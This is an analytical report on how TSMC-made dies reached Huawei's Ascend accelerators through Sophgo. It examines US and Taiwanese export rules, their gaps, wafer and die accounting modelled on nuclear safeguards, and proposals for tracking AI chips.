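SMIC could not easily replace the TSMC dies because so few of its own large dies worked. At the 20 percent yield that CSIS reported in early 2025, a wafer with 80 dies has 16 that work. To make 2.9 million working dies, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers, or nine months of its entire 7 nm output at the time, while TSMC would have needed about 50,000 wafers.

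Estimates of SMIC's yield differ. The Financial Times reported about 40 percent in February 2025. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggests that the Financial Times' sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance. Mizuho estimated about 30 percent for the 910C.

It is even less clear how many of these dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies, many of which would have to wait for memory. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made almost all the dies for the 910B and 910C, and SMIC few or none. He points out that the Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, is less powerful than the 910C, with a TPP of about 8,000 compared with 12,480. If Huawei could get the 910C's dies made in China in large numbers, it would have little reason to release a weaker chip.

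Epoch AI's explanation, that Huawei shrank the dies to raise the yield, does not require SMIC to have made none of the larger ones. A rough calculation shows how much Huawei stood to gain. A yield of 20 percent on a 665 mm² die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the formulas above give the following results for the Ascend 950's dies of about 400 mm²:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
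|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 20% | 38% |
| Good dies per wafer | 16 | 54 |
| Accelerators per wafer, before packaging losses | 8 | 27 |
| Peak speed relative to an H100 | 79% | about 50% |
| H100 equivalents per wafer | 6 | about 14 |

Huawei would therefore get more than three times as many accelerators and about twice the computing power from each wafer, even though each accelerator is slower. This estimate is rough because SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, whose defect rate is not public.

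SMIC has also been adding capacity. CSIS's sources said SMIC had obtained unused American equipment from other Chinese plants and aimed to process 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 a month by then and 60,000 in 2026 for all its advanced processes. They concluded that the bottleneck for the Ascend would shift from SMIC to HBM. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, so Huawei's output would fall that year unless it smuggled in more HBM.

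Huawei seems to have avoided this drop by using other memory. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Half are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Another 320,000 are 950DTs, a version with HBM, and the remaining 430,000 are 910Cs. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia in the same year.

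The two versions of the 950 would together contain about 2.1 million dies. At the yield in the table, SMIC could make them from roughly 40,000 wafers, less than one month of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. SMIC could therefore supply as many dies in a year as the lower estimate for TSMC's total contribution, although SMIC's dies would be smaller. SMIC also has no obligation to show US officials its production records.

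Demand has grown faster still. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The next generation, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960's dies on N+3 as well, and considers HBM supply the main limit on Huawei's production until about 2028.

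## The rules written in response and the gaps that remain

### The order to TSMC and the new listings

Within a month of the discovery, the US government restricted what TSMC could make for its other Chinese customers. Reuters reported on 10 November 2024, citing an unnamed person, that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI accelerators and graphics processors made on 7 nm or finer processes to China, starting the next day. The department issued the order in a letter, which it can do without first writing a public rule. The letter bound only TSMC, so it did not by itself stop a Chinese designer from taking the same chip to Samsung.

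In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, including Sophgo and PowerAIR. Fourteen were listed under China and two under Singapore. The listings cut off companies that BIS already suspected, but a new intermediary would not be on the list. At the same time, BIS issued a more general rule, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which also applies to orders from companies that nobody suspects.

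Taiwan also changed its controls in June 2025, when its trade authority added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply with strategic high-tech goods. TSMC would now need permission from both Taiwan and the US to supply Huawei directly. But this control also relies on a list of names, so it would not have shown that an order from Sophgo was for Huawei.

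### How the Foundry Due Diligence Rule works

Foundries had to comply with the rule from 31 January 2025. It covers every logic chip that is made on a 16/14 nm process or finer, or whose transistors are not flat, such as those with fins. A foundry or outside packaging company (OSAT) that wants to ship such a chip must presume that it exceeds the performance limits and is meant for data centres, and needs a licence unless it can overcome that presumption. A foundry that lacks information about a chip can therefore no longer treat it as harmless. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so a company that resells finished phones does not have to prove anything about the processors inside.

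BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction published that February, reprints the three ways to overcome the presumption.

The foundry may rely on a designer's datasheet that puts the chip below the limits if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS lists 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of the partner countries that BIS names, and no location or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It must also agree to supply information for the foundry's reports to BIS.

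The foundry may package the die itself, outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit.

Alternatively, one of 24 approved outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies may package the die and confirm the transistor count. The list includes ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC itself.

The two packaging routes do not depend on who designed the chip, so in 2025 they were open to Chinese designers. The transistor limits for both routes depend on whether the package contains HBM and on when the shipment takes place:

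| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no higher limit stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS probably meant the limit of 35 billion to continue through 2028, but the text does not provide for that.

A foundry can estimate a die's transistor count without knowing anything about the design, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. It then adds up the estimates for all the advanced logic dies in the package, which prevents customers from avoiding the limit by joining several smaller dies. The total is usually too high, because no design fills the whole die at maximum density. If it is over the limit, the foundry may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the customer's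 design file.

The rule was issued with some drafting errors. The January version of its licence table exempted exactly the category of chips that the rule was about, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected this in February. The correction did not fix a paragraph under which foundries should presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* the limits, which contradicts the rest of the rule. BIS's January explanation makes clear that it meant chips above the limits.

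Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the chips they make for authorized designers. Each report lists the designer's name and address, the product names and the number of chips sold. It includes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as whether it lacks a website, is ordering more than a company of its size would need, or is paying above the market price. If any answer is yes, the foundry has to look into it before going ahead.

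These reports do not cover approved designers, which BIS has already vetted, or Chinese designers, which cannot become authorized. If a Chinese customer's chip passed the transistor test, the foundry could ship it without reporting the quantity to BIS under this rule.

### Would the rule have stopped Sophgo's order?

TSMC made the Ascend 910B's die on a 7 nm process, so the presumption would have applied. Sophgo is Chinese and could be neither an approved nor an authorized designer, which means that TSMC could not have relied on its datasheet. That leaves the transistor count. TSMC's N7 process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the die measures 665.61 mm²:

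91 million × 665.61 ≈ 61 billion transistors

This is twice the limit. A count from the design file would probably have been lower, but even the estimate of 44 billion transistors based on Nvidia's A100 is well over the limit, and a 910C would have had twice as many. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence whichever company packaged the chip. It could have worked this out from the process and die size, without suspecting Huawei or relying on what Sophgo told it.

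The result would have been different if the order had come from a company in Taiwan with no Chinese parent. Such a company could have become an authorized designer, and TSMC could then have accepted its datasheet regardless of the die's transistor count. Declaring a TPP below about 3,940 would have kept a die of this size out of the category the presumption concerns, because its performance density would have been under 5.92. The die's true TPP is an estimated 6,400. BIS would have learned the customer's name and the number of chips from TSMC's report, but up to four months after the first shipments. PowerAIR could not have used this route because Singapore is not among the partner countries.

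The transistor limits also left room for smaller AI chips. A die on N7 can measure about 330 mm², half the size of the 910B's, before its estimated transistor count reaches 30 billion. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a chip under the limit would be an advanced AI chip, but this calculation suggests that one with half the computing power of a 910B could have overcome the presumption on transistor count alone. Such a chip would still be fast enough to need a licence if it was meant for data centres. Shipping it without one would have been illegal, but the foundry would have had less reason to ask about its performance.

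### Doubts about the rule after May 2025

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule depended partly on the AI Diffusion Rule, also issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and the foundry rule required foundries to presume that their chips fell into that category. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left exporters unsure which of the connected requirements still applied.

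Part of the confusion came from how BIS had rearranged its regulations. A legal commentary, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement, covering sales to companies with a Chinese parent wherever those companies were, into a new section. Some exporters wondered whether BIS had suspended that requirement too. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, a year after the original announcement, BIS said it had not. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covered products containing the chips.

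BIS continued to treat the foundry rule itself as valid, since it extended one of the rule's deadlines in 2026. From 13 April 2026, designers would have had to apply for approval to keep their authorized status, and applying would have preserved it for only 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this date to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications.

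Two senators, one from each party, still thought the controls on foundries were too weak. In June, they asked the administration to stop TSMC and other foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The May guidance had already said that sales to such subsidiaries required a licence, but a foundry can apply that requirement only if it knows who owns its customer and how powerful the chip is.

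Moolenaar's 6 August letter to BIS used Sophgo's orders as its main example. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that he called for the foundry rule to be enforced so that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers". His letter shows he doubted BIS was enforcing the rule, but does not establish that foundries were ignoring it. BIS does not publish the foundries' reports, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it checked them.

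### The November 2026 rule

BIS tightened the foundry controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Most of the rule concerns Chinese companies that use AI chips in foreign data centres over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. BIS's press release (2026) does not mention foundries, which may be one reason the rule's effect on ordinary chips surprised the industry.

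Under the new rule, designers in places where buying advanced AI chips requires a licence have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Besides China, these places now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent can also matter, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the change by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere. The change does not affect approved or authorized designers.

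The change mainly affects the packaging routes. 이 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*) that BIS had sharply cut back the route through approved OSATs to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. According to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, TSMC could previously check the technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs to establish that they fell outside the controls, but it can no longer do this for the affected customers, whose advanced chips now need a licence unless an exception applies.

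The ban on relying on customers' specifications, which Morales emphasises, changes little for Chinese designers because the 2025 rule already allowed foundries to trust only approved and authorized designers. The foundry's own measurements may no longer be enough either, which is a bigger change for Chinese customers.

The November rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS kept the presumption for foundries and tied it to current licence requirements, which removes much of the doubt that had existed since May 2025. BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments. It will accept them until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

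TSMC immediately halted affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customers obtained US licences, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Chinese designers could generally still use its 28 and 40 nm processes if their chips had no HBM and did not require advanced packaging. These conditions go further than the 2025 presumption, which did not cover chips with flat transistors on such old processes. Publicly, TSMC said only that it was aware of the new regulations and would comply.

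TSMC's internal guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks extend to orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. They address the problem that Sophgo's orders exposed more directly than a search of the Entity List does, but they work only if ownership or shipping records contain some trace of the real customer.

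A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November. Reuters could not verify how they had arranged this. If the source is right, the 2025 rule had not ended TSMC's production of AI chips for Chinese companies. This production may have been lawful, since chips below the performance limits did not need a licence, but a misdescribed chip would have been hardest to notice among them.

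### The investigation of TSMC

The Commerce Department has also been investigating TSMC over the dies that reached Huawei, and the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Neither the US government nor TSMC had announced a fine or settlement by early December 2026, though some outlets have wrongly described the possible penalty as a fine already imposed.

The $1 billion probably reflects the legal maximum, so BIS could settle for much less. The amount may also depend on which rule TSMC broke. The performance limits are easier to apply than the bar on supplying Huawei, because BIS would not have to show what TSMC knew about Huawei's involvement. But the limits based on TPP took effect only on 17 November 2023, and Sophgo placed orders in both 2023 and 2024. If half of the estimated $500 million in wafers left TSMC before that date, the maximum penalty for the rest would be $500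 million. To penalize the earlier shipments under the performance limits, BIS would have to show that they broke the narrower limits of 2022.

A large penalty would give foundries a strong reason to question unusual orders. It could also discourage them from searching their own records after a teardown. BIS normally reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, so how much credit it gives TSMC will influence whether other foundries report theirs.

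### Ways around the rules

A diverter's most promising option is now an authorized chip designer. Companies in Taiwan and the partner countries can be authorized without prior approval from BIS until the end of 2026, at least under the April extension. After that they will have to apply for approval, and their authorized status will expire after 180 days. The application should make it harder to set up a company for a single fraudulent order, because applicants have to disclose their owners, describe the chips they plan to make and agree to inspections by US officials.

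An approved designer could also order a chip on someone else's behalf. Foundries can accept the designer's datasheet and do not have to include its chips in their quarterly reports. Some approved companies, such as Broadcom and Marvell, routinely design chips for other companies, so an outside customer would not in itself look suspicious. However, these large companies would risk their access to every advanced foundry if they knowingly helped Huawei, so it seems more likely that a customer would deceive one of them.

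Ownership is another weak point. The new rule depends on where a designer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but Huawei could pay an intermediary with no Chinese parent to work for it. The Entity List has a related gap, because an affiliate of a listed company does not automatically face the same restrictions unless it is listed too. BIS extended the restrictions to certain affiliates in September 2025 but suspended the change that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. This gap matters less for advanced chips, which need a licence for any company with a Chinese parent, than for other goods.

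Switching from TSMC to Samsung or Intel has become less useful because the Foundry Due Diligence Rule applies to all three. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Samsung also told affected customers in November that it would stop certain deliveries while they applied for licences. SMIC remains outside the system, and US rules affect its output mainly by limiting the equipment it can buy.

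### The cost to lawful customers

The 2025 rule placed a fairly small burden on most companies. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year, and another 1,704 submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. Most of the foundries' large customers were approved or authorized, and other designers could use the packaging routes for smaller chips. The US chip industry still had reason to worry about losing foreign business, because about 70 percent of its revenue comes from customers abroad, according to comments on the rule from the Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025).

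The November rule is far more disruptive because it distinguishes less between AI accelerators and ordinary chips. Processes of 16 nm and below have been in use for about a decade, and Morales reports that the restrictions threaten chips for phones, televisions and cars. The old transistor limit would have let many of these through. A phone processor of 107 mm², the size of Huawei's Kirin 9000S, would have about 10 billion transistors on TSMC's N7 process, a third of the limit. A Chinese company ordering such a chip may now need a licence, even though TSMC can see that the chip is far too small to be a 910B.

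The rules also hurt companies outside China. Faisal cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused shipments to several non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. ETNews reported concern about lost orders for Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies. Start-ups in the five newly restricted countries may suffer most, since they are not on the approved list and lack the staff to deal with American licensing. How long the disruption lasts will depend on how quickly BIS handles the applications.

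In return, BIS closes the gap for small AI chips and no longer has to trust packaging companies' statements about chips for Chinese designers. A lower transistor limit might have achieved much of this with less burden. A chip with the 910B's performance per transistor needs about 15 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, the lowest level at which the performance-density limit applies. A 15-billion-transistor limit would have covered smaller AI dies like the one above, but not the 10-billion-transistor phone chip. It would also have covered some of the newest phone processors, which have more than 15 billion transistors, and BIS would have had to adjust it as designs changed.

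Neither a lower limit nor the November rule would stop a false customer in a trusted country. The 2025 rule, as written, was already strict enough for orders like Sophgo's, in which an openly Chinese company orders a very large die. The November rule mainly adds protection against smaller chips and Chinese-owned companies abroad, by requiring a licence for many harmless chips, which delays them.

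## Whether counting wafers and dies would have exposed the diversion

The rules of 2025 and 2026 require foundries to judge an order before they ship it. Regulators could also check afterwards that every die leaving a foundry ends up in a known product or warehouse. Counting dies at TSMC would have found nothing wrong, because none were missing. Counting them at the companies that received them would probably have exposed the diversion, but US officials had little ability to inspect companies in China.

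### How material accounting works

The method comes from nuclear inspections. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons report how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their reports. For each facility and period, it calculates the "material unaccounted for":

Unexplained difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

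The part in brackets is what the facility should still have according to its records, and the closing stock is what people find when they count or measure. The IAEA expects no difference between the two when a facility handles countable items, but small differences are normal for bulk material, such as powder, because measurements are never exact. The IAEA also compares the amount a sender declares with the amount the receiver measures.

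Chips go through similar handovers on their way from the foundry to the packaging company and the data centre. Each company should receive as many dies or chips as the previous one sent, and should be able to account for all of them as products, stock or scrap.

Dies are countable, so in principle every one can be accounted for. But if an inspector knows only how many wafers the foundry started and how many good dies it shipped, they have to estimate how many dies failed. Suppose a foundry processes 1,000 wafers with 80 dies each and normally gets a 60 percent yield. The inspector expects 48,000 good dies, but the foundry reports 45,000. Someone may have diverted the other 3,000, or the yield may have fallen to about 56 percent.

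The table shows how many dies someone would have to divert before the inspector was likely to notice. The numbers hold if the inspector's yield predictions are right on average and the inspector accepts a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Typical error in the predicted yield (one standard deviation) | Shortfall that raises an alarm | Diversion that the inspector detects 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
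| 1 percentage point | 1,300 dies | 2,300 dies |
| 2 percentage points | 2,600 dies | 4,700 dies |
| 5 percentage points | 6,600 dies | 11,700 dies |

If the inspector's estimate of die yield is typically off by 5 percentage points, a diverter could take a tenth of the good dies and go undetected two times out of three. Packaging adds uncertainty, because the inspector also has to estimate how many accelerators failed at that stage.

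Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by counting the bad dies too, since good and bad dies together must add up to 80,000. They would also have to check that the bad dies were useless, because a foundry could record working or partly working dies as scrap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that governments could buy broken AI chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them and use them in secret.

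### What the records would have shown

TSMC made the dies, received payment for them and shipped them to a customer it could name. An inspector comparing its wafer counts, test results, invoices and shipping papers would have found that they matched. The quarterly reports that BIS has required from foundries since 2025 would not show a diversion like this either, because they record what a foundry sold and not what the customer did with it.

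The gap would have appeared at Sophgo. If it had bought 2.9 million dies, it should have been able to show that it still had them, had built them into products or had sold them. Inspectors could have checked each of these answers:

- Unsold stock is easy to count. The roughly 50,000 wafers in the order would fill about 2,000 standard carriers of 25 wafers each.
- Sophgo's known AI chips were far too slow to contain this die. A new product with as much memory per die as Huawei's would have needed 11.6 million stacks of HBM, and the memory makers would have known whether Sophgo had bought them.
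- If Sophgo had sold the dies, it would have had to name the buyer, and inspectors could have asked to see the buyer's records.

Sophgo could have lied, but a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives an example from Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

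TSMC may have sent the dies straight to a packaging company, so an inspector would have needed records from several companies:

| Company | Records needed | What they could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Wafers started, test results, delivery addresses | How many good dies left the foundry and where they went first |
| Packaging company | Dies received, accelerators finished and failed, deliveries | Whether the dies went into Huawei's accelerators |
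| Sophgo | Purchases, stock, sales, payments | Who paid for the dies and who received them |
| Memory makers | HBM sales by customer | Whether Sophgo had bought memory for a product of its own |
| Huawei | Accelerators built, source of their dies | Whether Huawei used more dies than its declared suppliers had made |
| SMIC | Wafers started and good dies made for Huawei | How many of Huawei's dies must have come from elsewhere |

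Huawei's accounts would have shown a surplus of dies, since it had more than SMIC could have supplied. Outsiders could not see this surplus from production estimates alone, because even at the low yield CSIS reported, SMIC's 7 nm line could in theory have made the dies for all of Huawei's 2024 Ascends in about two months if it had made nothing else.

The timing of an inventory would also have mattered. Chip designers often hold stock for months, so a new customer with many dies and no product would not have looked suspicious at once. At the end of 2023, about nine months before the teardown, Sophgo might still have said that its product was on the way. By the end of 2024, that explanation would have been much harder to believe.

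Without such checks, discovery depended on a laboratory buying an accelerator card that contained TSMC-made dies. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says that this case and a case of server smuggling "came to light through happenstance" and suggest a larger illegal trade.

### A leak of 0.3 percent

The diverted dies were a tiny part of TSMC's business. According to heise online's *Expensive wafers bring TSMC a record year*, TSMC's revenue was about $90 billion in 2024, 30 percent more than in 2023. Revenue for the two years, during which Sophgo placed its orders, was therefore about $159 billion, and the estimated $500 million that Sophgo spent was 0.3 percent of it. TSMC's annual report states that processes of 7 nm and finer brought in 58 percent of wafer revenue in 2023 and 69 percent in 2024. Sophgo's spending was about 0.5 percent of the revenue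 from these advanced processes.

The same dies made up most of Huawei's supply. Even the lower estimate of their number would cover about 80 percent of the dies Huawei needed for its 2024 and 2025 Ascend chips. TSMC's output is so large that a share too small to notice in its accounts can sustain a national AI chip programme.

An audit that reconciled TSMC's output to within 1 percent could therefore have missed a diversion three times as large as this one. An inspector would need a measurement uncertainty of about 0.1 percent to detect a loss of 0.3 percent with the error rates used in the table above. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants, the lowest for any type of facility it lists, and 1 percent at plants that reprocess plutonium. Estimating the number of good dies from wafer starts is much less accurate than either, so inspectors would have to count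 individual dies.

Even perfect counting would not have been enough, because the error was about who the customer was, not how many dies were made. TSMC made 11,878 products for 522 customers in 2024, and a single false customer was enough to supply Huawei. A diverter can also order through several companies. If Huawei had used ten, and an audit had a 90 percent chance of catching each, at least one would have escaped detection about two times out of three. To catch all ten 95 percent of the time, the audit would need a 99.5 percent chance of catching each. In practice the odds would be somewhat better, since TSMC could search its files for the same design after catching one.

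Auditors could make the task easier by keeping a separate account for large dies suited to AI. Few customers order such dies, and Sophgo's purchases would have stood out among them. Auditors should also set their alarm threshold as a number of dies, based on how many a buyer would need for a significant AI programme. A threshold set as a percentage of TSMC's output would rise as TSMC grew, even though Huawei would need no more dies than before.

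### Proposals for tracking chips from the foundry

Researchers have proposed several systems of this kind, mostly for verifying future agreements on AI. Some start tracking at the wafer and others at the finished chip. TSMC reportedly exported the dies for Huawei unpackaged, so a register of finished chips would not have recorded them until they were packaged, when Huawei probably already had them.

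Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one of the most complete systems. It would let governments check what AI models others have trained, by inspecting a random sample of their chips. The inspectors need a complete list of chips to sample from, so the system starts at the foundry. An international group would monitor production at the world's most advanced plants, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. Companies would then have to transport wafers and dies securely and verifiably through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. A directory would link each finished chip's unique number to its final owner.

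This system covers bare dies, and under it Sophgo would have had to show who received them or be held responsible for the loss. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes holding the latest holder responsible, and adds random audits from foundries to data centres. It argues that inspectors would not need to check every chip or seller, because training a leading model takes so many chips. An order of nearly three million dies would be hard to hide from such audits if the register included dies.

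*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of randomly chosen AI chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could use cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers, and people with only a few chips could be exempt. A register of individual chips would make this easier but is not strictly necessary, according to the paper. The proposal refers to AI chips and has no separate rule for bare dies. An agreement based on it would have to count unpackaged dies as chips, or a shipment like Sophgo's could fall outside the agreement.

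*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on data centres. One of its schemes would install special verification hardware there and have the parties build a mutually trusted data centre to check computations without revealing secrets. This would show what known accelerators were doing, but it would not reveal dies in storage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, finds that Harack and colleagues also include foundry inspections, production tracking and a register of chip locations. The comparison does not specify whether the tracking starts with bare dies.

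Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include a location register and six include production tracking, but only three include foundry inspections. Only two include efforts to detect illegal chip trading, which was the problem in Huawei's case. Koopmanschap and Barten favour tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility.

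Other proposals would collect some of the records that an inspector would have needed:

- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would require producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers of AI chips. Foundries and packaging companies could help to track them, so the system could include dies.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have foundries report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body, which could carry out surprise audits. The foundry's report would cover the dies, but it would have named Sophgo as the buyer, so the result would depend on whether auditors followed up the sale.
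- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends registering important production plants and monitoring foundries continuously. This would reveal secret production, but TSMC's production for Sophgo was not secret.
- The draft treaty on superintelligence would collect sales records from AI chip companies, including Huawei, and from server makers and distributors. These records mainly concern finished products, so they could have revealed Huawei's accelerators but not the sale of dies to Sophgo.
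- A draft treaty article published by If Anyone Builds It would monitor the production of HBM and logic dies as well as packaging. Inspectors could then compare the number of dies with the amount of memory.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that evading a chip register would require large-scale smuggling or fabrication. Huawei obtained fabrication on that scale from TSMC by having another company place the order. A register therefore makes evasion harder only if someone checks that the registered customers are genuine.

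A unique identifier on each die would help with all of these systems. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, explains that foundries can burn an identifier into each die during testing, before packaging. It typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, and an inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. The post argues that TSMC almost certainly has a list of these identifiers and should publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry, so that an insider could not secretly delete chips from the list. The fingerprint would not have exposed Sophgo, because nobody needed to falsify TSMC's records. Huawei also designed the die, so it might have been able to leave out the identifier or block access to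 it.

### Cost, secrecy and cooperation

Tracking would probably cost little compared with the value of the chips. At $500 million for 2.9 million dies, each working die cost about $172, so spending $1 per die on tracking would add less than 1 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also predicts that a register would be cheap, and notes that a few companies hold most AI chips. Tracking would cost more between the foundry and the data centre because, as Shavit points out, packaging is less concentrated than advanced chipmaking. Auditing customers would add to the cost, which is another reason to limit the system to dies suited to AI.

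Secrecy is a more serious objection. A foundry's yield affects its prices and shows competitors how well its process works, while its order records reveal customers' plans. Inspectors would need both to check that the counts balance. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) suggests neutral verification bodies and ways to share data that protect confidential information. A neutral body could, for example, examine the records and report only whether they balanced. Baker and colleagues add that declaring who owns chips is less sensitive than declaring what the chips are computing. They acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

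Cooperation would be hardest to get from the companies and countries under suspicion. A foundry could make audits a condition of supply, which might have stopped Sophgo but would give no access to SMIC. Making the latest holder of the dies responsible for them is also a weak deterrent for a company that exists only to place one order, since it has little to lose. The foundry would have a stronger reason to check its customers if it remained responsible until an inspector had confirmed where the dies went.

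An international agreement could give inspectors access to SMIC and Huawei, but China would have to accept it, presumably in return for similar access to American companies. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant that inspectors could not track. They assess only whether this is technically possible, not the political obstacles, which would be considerable for SMIC.

Even a complete system would start with an unknown number of existing chips and dies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million, or 22 percent, include 1.1 million attributed to China. The work on hardware-enabled guarantees proposes a census based on chipmakers' records, which should find most chips easily because they are in large data centres. Stored dies would be much harder to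 find, since they use no power and give off no heat. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a way to estimate a chip's location remotely from how quickly it answers a signal, but the method reveals little before someone installs the chip, so it would not help find stored dies either. For a die stockpile like Huawei's, a census would have to rely on the foundry's old order records and whatever the owner chose to declare.

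## What tracing dies to their factory can verify

The Ascend teardowns proved that TSMC dies had reached Huawei, but verifying a limit on AI chips takes more than that. Inspectors have to detect a breach, attribute it to whoever is responsible and estimate its size. They may also have to certify that no undeclared chips exist, which is much harder.

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) separates two goals of such inspections. Completeness means accounting for every chip that could train a model, and correctness means that the known chips are doing what their owners declared. Tracing a die to its factory does not help with correctness, because a die keeps no record of what it has computed. It can prove that a declaration is incomplete if it turns up even one unexplained die, but it cannot rule out undeclared chips, however many dies are explained.

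### Detecting a breach

A single TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator shows that the controls failed if TSMC made it after the September 2020 deadline. Nine months before it reported on the 910B, TechInsights found a TSMC chip in a Huawei laptop, but TSMC had supplied that chip legally, before the deadline.

A laboratory can only find such a die if it opens an accelerator that contains one. If it picks accelerators at random, its chance of success is:

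P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a share p of accelerators contain diverted dies and the laboratory opens n accelerators, the chance that it finds no diverted dies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many accelerators it has to open.

| Share with diverted dies | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
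| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

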